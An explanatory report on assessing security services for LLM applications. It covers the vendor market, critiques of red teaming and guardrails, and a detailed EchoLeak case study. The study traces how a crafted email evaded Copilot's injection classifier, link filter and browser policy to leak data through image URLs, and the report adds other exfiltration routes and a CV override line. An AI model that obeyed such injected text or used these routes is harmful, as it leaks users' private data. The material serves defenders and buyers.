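# Quality and assessment of security services for applications built on large language models

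## What an LLM-integrated application is and what security firms sell

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text comes next. An LLM-integrated application is software that sends text to such a model and uses the reply to answer users or take actions. Examples include customer-service chatbots, email assistants and coding tools. The software around the model connects it to customer records, inboxes and payment systems, so a mistake in that software can expose private data or move money. Security firms now offer to review, attack, filter, monitor, audit and certify these applications. Buyers have trouble telling good work from bad, partly because vendors can use one phrase for several different jobs.

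### One request, from question to answer

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant, and a logged-in customer types, "My kettle arrived cracked. Can I have my money back?" The application's code combines this message with other text before sending it to the model. The developer's instructions, called the system prompt, come first. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the system prompt as a plain-language account of what the application is for. The shop's might say that the assistant deals with orders, stays polite and never refunds more than £50. The code then adds the customer's message. It also searches the shop's files for relevant passages, perhaps the returns policy and a few reviews that mention cracked kettles, and adds those. This search step, which developers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets the model answer from documents it was not trained on.

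The model receives all this as one long text and continues it. If the shop has given the model tools, which are functions it can call through the application, the continuation may be a request to look up order 4417. The model cannot access the order database directly, so ordinary code runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide that grew out of one engineering team's internal notes, describes the exchange as a single growing document. In an agent, the model chooses a series of tool calls to complete a task, in this case the lookup, followed by the refund and a confirmation email. Finally, the application displays an answer in the customer's browser, often with links or images.

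Untrusted text enters this process at several points besides the chat box. Customers and reviewers may be hostile, and the order record may contain a delivery note typed by a stranger. In *Practical LLM Security*, a talk about flaws that NVIDIA's security staff had seen in deployed systems, Harang (2024) counts anyone who can get content into the model's input as an attacker. Harang concludes that developers should treat the model's output as something an attacker can control too.

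That makes the display step risky as well. When a browser loads an image, it sends the image's full web address to a server. An attacker who gets the model to write an image address containing private data will receive that data as soon as the page appears. *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025) lists 14 reports of data-stealing attacks between April 2023 and February 2025, on products including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. Such theft is possible when a system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

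Ordinary code should enforce access rights wherever the model receives data or triggers actions. The retriever, which searches the files, should return only documents that this customer may read. Whatever the model has asked for, the code that runs the tools should check that order 4417 belongs to the person logged in and that the refund is under the limit. The £50 rule in the system prompt is no substitute for these checks. According to OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a non-profit that publishes free security material, injected text can defeat any control that exists only in a system prompt.

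OWASP therefore advises testers to bypass the model by querying the search index directly with different users' credentials and sending hand-made requests to the code that controls the tools. A retriever that returns a document the user isn't allowed to see fails the test even if the model then does not use it. Harang describes how this happens in practice when a company connects its assistant to all its internal documents. Employees have set the permissions on many of them badly, and the search is good enough to find those documents.

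### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Databases once had a problem that looks similar, called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases, and a website might build a command by inserting a customer's text directly into a line of SQL. A customer who typed a quotation mark and then a command could end the data early, and the database would run the rest. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program marks a slot for the customer's text and the database engine never interprets anything in that slot as a command.

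A model's input has no equivalent of that slot. In an example from one of Harang's slides, an application asks a model to translate a text into German, but the text contains an instruction to forget the translation and give the square root of 144. The model may translate the sentence, answer "12" or do both, because all three are plausible continuations. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that the comparison with databases is dangerous for this reason. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it.

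Developers label the parts of the input, and model makers train their models to give some labels priority over others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but says they "do not create a hard security boundary". In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured models' internal states and found that the models infer who is speaking largely from how a text sounds, even when its label names a different speaker.

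David C thinks it is very possible that no one will ever fully close this gap. The resulting advice is to make attacks less likely, limit the damage they can do, and consider doing without an LLM where the remaining risk is too high. Buyers should beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security organisations, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. It proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Separate code would check each of the model's requests against a policy and give each component only the access its task requires (least privilege).

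The policy is hard to write because an agent's task changes with what the user types, whereas a phone app does a fixed set of things and its developer can list the permissions in advance. If the policy doesn't match what the user wanted, code can enforce it perfectly and still allow something the user never wanted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats reliably translating user requests into exact permissions as an open research problem.

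### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 for a kind of attack that others had already found. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the application's developer or user. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software scores CVs with an LLM. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction is in material the application reads, and the recruiter, who is both the user and the victim, did not type it.

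A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to play a character who obeys no rules, and then ask the character how to build a weapon. NIST lists this kind of role-play among the manual jailbreaking techniques. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the attack need not involve anyone else's data.

Usage varies a good deal. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two widely used attack catalogues, OWASP's Top 10 for LLMs and MITRE ATLAS, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. Harang, by contrast, put jailbreaking under the heading "Still not a security issue".

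The distinction matters to buyers because a vendor that promises "prompt injection protection" may mean either problem. Willison imagines an email assistant called Marvin that receives a message asking it to find password-reset emails and forward them to a stranger. A filter built to catch weapon recipes could easily let this message through because it contains no violence or abuse.

### What the firms sell

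| Service | Question it answers | Who performs it | What the buyer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | If an attacker controls the model's output, what can the attacker reach? | Security engineers who study the design and code | A list of weak points and proposed changes |
| Penetration test | Can a skilled attacker break into this system, within agreed limits? | Authorised testers, usually from outside | A report of the flaws they demonstrated |
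| AI red teaming | Can hostile input make the model or application do harm? | Consultants, an automated tool or both | Anything from a score on stock prompts to a full test report |
| Guardrail | Does this input or output look harmful? | Software, often itself a model, that checks live traffic | A filter that blocks what it judges harmful |
| Monitoring | Is someone attacking the application now? | Logging software and the people who watch it | Records and alerts |
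| Audit | How far does the company or product meet a set of written requirements? | An internal or outside auditor | Findings against those requirements |
| Attestation | Do the company's stated controls meet stated criteria? | An independent accountant | A report with the accountant's opinion |
| Certification | Does an organisation, product or person meet a published standard? | An assessment body | A certificate with a stated scope |

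Penetration testing has the more settled meaning of the services that involve attacking the application. The NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* page defines it as gaining assurance in a system by trying to breach its security with an adversary's tools and techniques. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* compares it to a yearly financial audit, in that it shows whether a company's own process for finding flaws is working and should not be the main way the company finds them.

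The term "AI red teaming" is much looser. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) reports that many buyers struggle to tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. Even a capable team finds only what it is equipped to look for. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* gives the analogy of a bank hiring people to test its defences. Lockpicks help them test the doors but could give them away if they are trying to talk their way past the staff. OWASP asks testers to run each attack several times and report how often it worked, because a model can respond differently to the same input. It also asks them to list the kinds of attack they did not try.

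Guardrails and monitoring services keep running after testing ends, but either can create new leaks. Harang gives the example of a company that blocks any mention of a secret project. A user asks about "project c", then "project cass", and each time the assistant replies that it has found nothing. When the user tries "project cassiterite", the assistant says it cannot discuss that, which confirms the name. Harang regards guardrails as a supplement and thinks the sound way to keep a model from leaking data is to keep the data away from it.

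David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones can give early warning. But these logs may contain customers' private messages, and Harang would rather not record prompts and responses at all. A company that wants both privacy and early warning has to decide what to log and who may read it.

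Audits, attestations and certificates compare something with a written requirement. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, defines an audit as gathering relevant information and evaluating it objectively to see how far specified requirements are met. Someone has to set those requirements before the audit starts. If they don't include a check in the tool code for who owns an order, the shop could pass with that flaw.

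The vocabulary also separates assessors by their independence. An outside consultant who performs an internal audit under the company's control counts as part of the company. In accreditation, an authoritative body confirms that a certifier is competent and impartial.

"Attestation" has two meanings. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it covers any statement that someone has shown requirements are met, including a company's declaration about itself. Certification is attestation by an independent third party. American accountants use "attestation" for examinations they perform. The best known of these for technology suppliers is SOC 2, a report on a service company's controls over security and related matters. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) stresses that SOC 2 is an examination signed by a licensed accountant, "not a certification".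 A supplier that advertises itself as "SOC 2 certified" is therefore using the wrong word, though it may well have a genuine report. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a statement of conformity does not by itself give the buyer any contractual or legal guarantee.

### The application, the firm's work and the evidence

The security of the application, the quality of the firm's work and the strength of the evidence about either can each be good or bad independently of the others. Suppose the shop hires a tester and gets back a report with no serious findings. The tester may have carefully tested a well-built application, or may have only run 500 stock jailbreak prompts through the chat box and never touched the refund tool. In the second case, the report would be the same whether the application was secure or had serious flaws. In a different case, a skilled team might find a serious flaw and the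 shop might fix it, but the shop's customers could see only a badge on its website.

In the British government's scheme for approving penetration testers, the NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* sets separate requirements for the testing company, its technical method and the reports it writes. A ministry that hires a member of the scheme learns something about the firm before any testing begins. To learn about its own system, it has to read the report and check which parts of the system the testers tried to break.

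## The market: products, takeovers and the buyer's problem

Many firms that sell AI red teaming and guardrails are only a few years old, and larger companies have begun to buy them. A customer may choose an independent tester and learn a few months later that it now belongs to the maker of the model being tested. Promptfoo's users faced this situation in March 2026, when OpenAI agreed to buy the company.

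### What OpenAI bought

Ian Webster began Promptfoo as a spare-time project while leading the LLM engineering team at Discord, a chat service. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, he had found that existing security scanners could not deal with prompt injection. Webster and Michael D'Angelo turned the project into a company in 2024.

The product automatically attacks the customer's application. It connects through the chat window or a programming interface and uses a model to write messages like those a hostile user might send. When an attack works, the software records it, analyses why it worked and uses the result to write a stronger one. It also looks for failures specific to the application, such as a homework tutor giving political opinions. Developers could use a free open-source version, whose code anyone may read and change,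 while large companies could pay for an enterprise platform.

Promptfoo has reported fast growth, but its figures are hard to compare. In July 2025, *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack* (Webster and D'Angelo) reported 125,000 developers. It put the number of Fortune 500 companies using the product in production at "more than 30" in one place and "40+" in another. Eight months later, *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* (Webster and D'Angelo) reported 350,000 developers, and teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 (over 125 companies). The later Fortune 500 figure may include any company where one team uses the free tool. None of these numbers measures how many flaws the product finds or misses.

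Promptfoo had 23 staff and had raised $23.4 million from investors. OpenAI did not disclose what it paid for the company. Press reports put Promptfoo's earlier valuation at $86 million (Kovacs, *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*) or about $119 million (CRN, *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*), and both cite the data firm PitchBook.

OpenAI (2026) planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. Customers would get automated security tests as standard, along with records to show auditors and regulators. OpenAI also promised to keep developing the open-source project, and Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI and still under the same permissive licence. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes a managed testing service that the company offers to large customers under its own name.

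### Whether a model maker's tester can be independent

OpenAI earns money when companies build on its models, and it now owns Promptfoo, a tool that companies use to test those models. Basil Brightmoor (2026), a blogger, argues that a company can no longer describe a Promptfoo test of an OpenAI model as independent in a compliance report, even if the software and the results are unchanged. TinyFish, an AI company, compares the arrangement with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron while earning more than half of its Enron fees from non-audit work. TinyFish also concedes that built-in testing will reach many developers who would otherwise not test at all.

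The comparison with Andersen only partly fits. Enron wanted a clean audit, whereas a shop that tests its own assistant usually wants to hear about the flaws. Many of those flaws will be in the shop's code, such as an order-lookup tool that fails to check who owns an order. OpenAI has no obvious reason to hide them, because they reflect badly on the shop and not on the model. The conflict of interest matters more when the shop uses Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's model and a competitor's, or to decide whether Frontier is safe enough. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has biased any test, but a buyer would struggle to detect a small bias in which attacks the tool tries or how it grades the replies.

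Some of the tool runs where users cannot inspect it. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* lists tests that need the company's servers, including tests for indirect prompt injection and for whether one user can reach another user's records. Unless the user has connected an OpenAI account, those servers also grade the results by default, so they receive both the attack and the application's reply. A company that builds on a model from one of OpenAI's competitors could therefore be sending OpenAI a description of its application and examples of how it fails. Customers can avoid this by paying for a version that runs entirely on their own machines.

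The founders promised to keep supporting other makers' models, and users can still choose an Anthropic model to do the grading. As a check, the shop can have two companies' models grade the same replies, then read the cases where they disagree. This would not reveal attacks the tool never tried, so an important decision still calls for a second tester. OpenAI also uses outsiders for its own systems. In November 2026 it announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would work with its staff to attack its defences.

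### Other takeovers and funding

The trade publication SecurityWeek tracked 426 mergers and acquisitions in 2025. Kovacs reports that 13 of them involved AI companies, up from eight the year before. In August 2026, Anaconda, which distributes data science software, bought the AI security firm Enkrypt AI. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026), the purpose was to add security, governance and compliance features to Anaconda's platform.

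Established security companies are also adding these products to what they already sell. Sacra's market research piece *Bundling Threatens Independent AI Security* cites Cisco, which includes red teaming and guardrails in a wider security package, and SentinelOne, which bought Prompt Security. A bank that already uses Cisco can add AI security when it renews its contract. This saves the paperwork of a separate purchase, but it may also mean that nobody at the bank compares the AI product with its competitors.

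Investors have meanwhile put large sums into firms that are still independent. In June 2026, Axios (2026) reported a $64 million round for Straiker, which secures AI agents. Zenity (2026), in the same business, announced $125 million in August. At the start of September, AIR (2026) announced $50 million for a "firewall" that checks what agents take in from outside. AIR was six months old, according to CTech's *Six-month-old AIR Security raises $50 million to build a firewall* (2026). HiddenLayer (2026) announced $100 million a day after AIR. The four rounds total $339 million in a little over two months.

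HiddenLayer's investors include Microsoft's venture fund, so a company that sells AI assistants can have a financial interest in a security vendor without owning it. A buyer who cares about independence should ask about shareholders as well as parent companies.

Funding shows what investors expect to sell, which may not reflect how well a product works. SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026) reports that HiddenLayer's recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in a year, but such growth is easier from a small base. Forecasts need even more caution. Axios's coverage of the Straiker news included a prediction that companies will have more than a billion AI agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. That total depends heavily on what the forecaster counts as an agent, and it doesn't show how many agents will need a separate security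 product.

### Schulhoff's account of a sale

The best-known criticism of the industry is *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, by Sander Schulhoff, who works in the industry and ran HackAPrompt, a prompt injection contest that collected over 600,000 attacks. The essay argues that most vendors sell two products, automated red teaming and guardrails, and that neither is worth much to most buyers. Schulhoff also sells courses, a certification exam, advice and private red teaming. The essay advises companies to hire or train an expert and advertises the courses at the end.

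The essay describes a typical sale, though Schulhoff admits the account is "somewhat speculative". The head of security at a large company has heard that prompt injection is a serious problem and calls a vendor. The vendor runs its automated attacks and shows that the company's chatbot can give customers bad advice or produce hate speech. Alarmed, the head of security asks what to do, and the vendor offers a guardrail that it says will catch almost every attack. The company signs a large contract.

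Some firms sell both testing and protection. HiddenLayer offers red-team exercises and live protection. Promptfoo's range in 2025 covered red teaming, guardrails and monitoring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Promptfoo raises $18.4M to build AI security and evaluation platform* (2025). *Partnering with Air*, by AIR's investor Sequoia Capital, praises the founders for finding a security hole, publishing it and then releasing a product to close it. This is fine if the hole is real, which publication lets others check, and the product closes it. Schulhoff objects that with language models the vendor can be sure of finding a hole before it starts looking, and that the guardrail does not close the hole.

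### Every model can be broken

Schulhoff argues that because no current model resists every prompt injection or jailbreak, automated tools will always find prompts that work, and a buyer learns almost nothing from seeing them succeed. If a vendor would have found a bad reply in any chatbot, finding one in the buyer's chatbot is no reason to think it is worse than others.

"Always" is a little too strong, because a model can be imperfect without a particular tool finding the flaw in the time available. The argument also applies only to the bare fact that some attack succeeded. A report that an attack made the shop's assistant refund £500 to the wrong person would be informative, because a well-built refund tool would have blocked the refund. Schulhoff accepts this and recommends that companies test the connections between the model and the rest of their software.

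Schulhoff argues that guardrails cannot fill the gap. If each attempt to get past a filter has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and 500 attempts raise it to over 99%. Real attackers can do better by learning from each failure, which is how Schulhoff and researchers from three AI companies broke a range of published defences. Schulhoff's own calculation uses the number of possible prompts, which has about a million digits, so a filter that stops 99% of them still leaves an astronomical number. This proves little, because most of those prompts would be gibberish.

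By the same calculation, a guardrail might help if the shop acts on its warnings. An attacker who needs 100 attempts triggers up to 99 warnings, and the shop could suspend the account after five. Schulhoff replies that guardrails did not deter people in live contests, though some guardrails took longer to get past. But contestants are there to break the guardrail and risk nothing by failing. A thief with a stolen account might give up sooner, unless it is easy to open another account.

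### A chatbot with access to customer records

Schulhoff next argues that most companies have little to lose. If a chatbot has no access to private data or tools, a user who tricks it into writing something vile could have got the same text from a public model. Schulhoff also considers a chatbot that searches company documents safe, as long as the company has set its data permissions properly. He therefore recommends that buyers spend on permissions, on isolating any code the model runs and on staff who understand the subject.

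Schulhoff is clearly right about where to spend the money in the case of the shop's support assistant. Suppose an attacker opens an account and asks for order 4418, which belongs to someone else. A guardrail may well let the request through because it looks like any other question about an order. An ownership check in the tool's code stops it, however the attacker words it.

Suppose the attacker instead posts a kettle review containing a hidden instruction. Another customer asks about a cracked kettle, and the assistant retrieves the review. The model follows the instruction, looks up this customer's home address and leaks it to the attacker through an image URL. Every permission check passes, because customers may see their own details and anyone may read reviews.

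Correct permissions did not prevent this theft. Schulhoff describes the same kind of attack on an email assistant but overlooks it when reassuring readers about chatbots that search documents. The shop needs to control where data can go as well as who can read it, for example by refusing to display images from outside addresses. This is a change to ordinary code and does not require a guardrail, so Schulhoff's broader advice still holds.

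Support staff are a harder case because an employee may need to look up any customer, so an assistant working for that employee needs wide access too. The shop could limit how many records the assistant opens in an hour and make a person approve any message that leaves the company. These measures reduce the damage from successful attacks but don't prevent the attacks. Paying for monitoring is reasonable because some risk remains, and Schulhoff counts monitoring, compliance and governance among the useful things that AI security companies sell.

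### The vendors' side

Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, gave a different reason for automated attacks in 2025, arguing that manual testing could not keep up with the pace of development. They wanted companies to rerun attacks every time they change a model, a prompt or a tool. This partly answers Schulhoff. If the attack success rate on the shop's assistant rises from 2% to 20% after a change to the system prompt, the developers have learned something useful, even though neither version was unbreakable.

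Gray Swan, which sells both attack software and defences, shares Schulhoff's dislike of generic testing. Gray Swan's *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil* (2026) does not mention Schulhoff, but it warns buyers about vendors that:

- talk more about frameworks, such as OWASP's list of risks, than about what the buyer's system can do;
- generate their attacks with the same model they are protecting, so that attacker and defender have the same blind spots;
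- dwell on threats to model training when the buyer only rents a finished model;
- claim that a safe model is enough, although no model knows which of the buyer's database tables are sensitive;
- cannot explain what happens when an agent breaks the rules with no attacker involved, for instance by deleting backups after a request to clear out "old files";
- run stock attacks and ignore the buyer's own tools, data and policies;
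- describe AI security as easy, or as ordinary cybersecurity.

Most of this is sensible. A vendor who has not asked what the shop's assistant can do cannot know that refunds are the thing to attack. But the warning about supply chains needs care, because a company that rents its model still installs other people's software around it. AIR's whole business depends on the finding that many add-ons for agents come from untrusted sources. The last warning could also mislead, because access checks are ordinary cybersecurity, and in the order 4418 example they worked better than anything specific to AI.

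Gray Swan offers its own products as the remedy for three of the seven signs. They include a public arena where over 15,000 people attack models and an automated attacker called Shade, which tailors its attacks to each customer. These may be good products, but the list is still sales material. A poor vendor can also easily study it and learn to open with "Tell me what your agent can do" before running the usual 500 prompts. OWASP publishes longer criteria for choosing a tester.

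### A market for lemons

In "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how bad products can drive out good ones when only the seller knows which is which. The title refers to bad used cars. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, applied the idea to computer security in "Why Information Security Is Hard" (2001). Buyers who cannot tell secure software from insecure software will not pay extra for security, so companies that spend money on it are at a disadvantage. Anderson also argued that vendors who pay for the evaluation of their own products will look for the least demanding laboratory.

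Some invented prices show how this could happen in security testing. Suppose a careful test of the shop's assistant costs the tester £30,000 and is worth £40,000 to the shop, while a run of stock prompts costs £2,000 and is worth £5,000. Half the firms do careful work, but the shop cannot tell which. An average test is worth £22,500 to the shop, so it will not pay more than that. Careful firms would lose at least £7,500 on every job, so they leave or start cutting corners. Once buyers realise that only stock prompts are on offer, they will pay no more than £5,000. The shop and a careful tester would both have been happy with a price of £35,000, but that sale no longer happens. With these figures, careful firms can survive only if buyers believe that at least five firms in seven are careful.

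As in this market model, buyers of LLM security tests can't easily judge quality, because a clean report may follow hardly any testing. In one respect they are worse off than car buyers, who soon find out if the engine is bad. If nobody attacks the buyer's application for a year, the buyer can't tell whether the test was good or useless.

Buyers can get better information. Promptfoo's basic tool is free, so the shop can run stock prompts itself before paying anyone, then ask what a consultant would add. It can also build a copy of the assistant with fake customer data, put five known flaws in it and see how many a tester finds. If a careful tester has an 80% chance of finding each flaw and a careless tester 10%, the careful tester will find three or more about 94% of the time and the careless one less than 1% of the time. These detection rates are assumptions too, but they show how a small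 trial can separate firms whose sales presentations sound the same.

Akerlof's sellers know the quality of what they are selling, but guardrail vendors may not. Vendors often test a guardrail against a fixed set of old prompts that people wrote to attack other models, and, as Schulhoff points out, this makes the guardrail look better than it is. A vendor that relies on such a test may believe its own figures.

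Akerlof's buyers are also suspicious, and their suspicion pushes prices down. The head of security in Schulhoff's story, by contrast, believes the vendor and signs a large contract. A market of such overconfident buyers can keep growing for as long as they remain overconfident. Schulhoff expects a "market correction" once companies realise that guardrails do not do what vendors claim. If buyers then distrust every vendor equally, the lemons problem would take hold, and careful firms would suffer along with the rest.

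Some buyers may not mind poor quality. A company that needs a test report only to satisfy a regulator or close a sale can be content with the £5,000 version. The people at risk are then the customers whose records the assistant can open, and they had no say in choosing the tester.

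## EchoLeak: how an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a start-up that sold protection for AI systems, found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending an employee an email. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed it before the two companies made it public on 11 June 2025. Microsoft had several defences in place, and the researchers published an account of how they got past each one.

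### Discovery, severity and fix

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aim's researchers took about three months to work out how Copilot operates. They reported the flaw privately in January. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then discovered further problems around the flaw in May. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss thought five months was a very long time for such a repair. He said the delay was partly because the right teams at Microsoft had to learn about a new kind of vulnerability. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, dates the final fix to May.

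Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. In its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft describes the flaw as "fully mitigated" and says it published the advisory for transparency.

The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) includes two severity scores out of ten, 9.3 ("critical") from Microsoft and 7.5 ("high") from the US National Vulnerability Database. Neither score depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw. Both scorers judged that an attacker could expose highly confidential data without an account or any help from the user. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component, which adds 1.1 points, and that an attacker could tamper with some data, which adds 0.7.

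Microsoft said it had dealt with the problem before any customers were harmed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 14 June. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk, but that there was no evidence any had been attacked.

Outsiders cannot check Microsoft's statement. Reddy and Gujral point out that a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, so the absence of complaints means little. The best evidence would be in Microsoft's server records, but Microsoft does not explain in its advisory whether or how it searched them. The statement is still plausible, because the finders kept the flaw secret until it was fixed.

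### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Suppose a sales manager asks Copilot what price the company agreed with a client, Hartley. Copilot searches the manager's mailbox, files and chats, and gives the model the passages that match best. One is from the Hartley contract, and another is from an email that an attacker wrote to seem relevant to many everyday office questions.

The model receives the contract and the email as one text. The email contains an instruction, hidden among ordinary business language, to put the most sensitive information available into a web address. Copilot's answer includes an image at that address. The manager's browser tries to load the image, which sends the Hartley price to the attacker's server log.

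Goldman describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the finders' report, instead describes a search that starts when the user asks a question. "Zero-click" therefore means that the victim only had to use Copilot normally. According to Ravia, the attack could take anything in the model's input, including the chat history and the documents Copilot had just retrieved, so an employee who asked about parental leave would probably have exposed less than the manager who asked about Hartley.

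Microsoft's first safeguard was a classifier meant to catch prompt injections before they reached the model. The researchers who found EchoLeak worded their email as if its instructions were for the human recipient, and never mentioned an AI. Work emails are full of instructions to the reader, so little in this one marked it as an attack. Ravia adds that developers need good collections of real injections to train such classifiers, but these are scarce.

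Once the email was past the classifier, nothing separated it from the contract. Copilot's permission checks didn't stop the attack, because the manager was allowed to read both. Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text directs the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot should answer from internal sources by default and use outside emails only when the user asks for them. This would have blocked the attack when the manager asked only about the contract. It would help less if the manager asked whether Hartley's latest email matched the agreed price, because Copilot would then need both documents.

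The attack next had to get past a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. The model writes these answers in Markdown, a formatting notation that has several ways to write a link, and the filter missed some of them. It also missed some ways to write an image. Browsers load images automatically, so the attacker no longer needed the manager to click a link.

The browser had its own protection, a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a page may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but some of the roughly 30 entries covered whole families of Microsoft sites, and one of those sites hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server. The researchers who discovered EchoLeak had already found a similar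 route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it required the victim to accept an invitation first.

Copilot also normally cites the emails and documents it used for an answer, which might have made the manager suspicious. In their email, the finders asked the reader not to mention the email, and Copilot did not cite it.

In an explanation published a month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) divides its defences into probabilistic ones, such as the classifier, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The link filter and the browser policy were deterministic, but EchoLeak got past both because the filter caught only certain ways of writing a link and the policy blocked only sites missing from its allowlist. A buyer whose vendor promises deterministic protection should ask exactly which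 attacks it rules out.

Microsoft says it looks for variants when someone reports a flaw. Its example is a data leak through Markdown images, which the researcher Johann Rehberger reported. EchoLeak also used Markdown images, but written differently, which shows how hard it is to find every variant. Microsoft advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to design their systems to contain the damage.

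Customers could do little about EchoLeak themselves. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented it. Microsoft lets companies label sensitive files and restrict Copilot's use of them. This could have protected the Hartley contract, but it would also have prevented Copilot from answering the manager's question.

The two detailed accounts of the case are weak evidence of which defences would have worked. Ravia recommends a guardrail that Aim developed from the findings, but gives no test results for it. Reddy and Gujral include a table of which defences would have stopped each step, and at one point call its entries the results of "our tests". But they say elsewhere that they ran no experiments and did not reproduce the attack, so the table shows only what they expect each defence to do.

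### The lethal trifecta

EchoLeak had all three parts of the lethal trifecta, which Willison described in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The private data was the contract, the untrusted content was the stranger's email, and the means of sending the data out was the image request.

On the day EchoLeak was disclosed, Willison described it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral write that prompt injection was largely theoretical before EchoLeak, but Willison is closer to the truth, because researchers had been reporting leaks since 2023. EchoLeak went further in that the victim did not have to direct the assistant to the malicious material, and the attack got past several defences in a row.

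The trifecta is useful to buyers because they can check for it without knowing any particular attack. Removing any one of the three parts prevents this kind of theft. Copilot would be pointless without the company's private data, and much less helpful if it ignored every email from outside. For this reason, Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest part to remove, and most vendors have responded to reported leaks by blocking the route the data took.

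OpenAI now offers this as an option in ChatGPT called Lockdown Mode, which began reaching ordinary accounts in June 2026. The mode limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but it does not stop a malicious document from distorting ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was for people at higher risk, because it makes the product less useful. Willison welcomed the mode, but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

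Two other cases that Willison describes show that it is difficult to block every way for data to leak. In September 2025, researchers reported a leak in Salesforce's Agentforce, which, like Copilot, had a list of approved image sites. One of the approved domain names had expired, so the researchers registered it and received the data there. In the other case, Anthropic had allowed Claude to open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages Claude had already opened. In July 2026, Ayush Paul described a website that used such links to make Claude spell out a user's name through the ones it chose to follow. Anthropic then removed Claude's ability to follow links from pages it had opened.

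The trifecta is a test for data theft, but prompt injection can also harm a company when no data leaves its network. In July 2026, Willison reported on an attack in which hidden instructions in one document made Copilot for Word alter a second document and copy the instructions into it, so the second document could infect others. Håkon Måløy, who found the problem, had given Microsoft 144 days to work on it, but there was still no fix for the whole class of attack.

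### The confused deputy

An older idea from computer security covers both theft and this kind of damage. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file where it should write debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there.

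Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer typed the name of the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system's check passed and the compiler overwrote the bills. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart.

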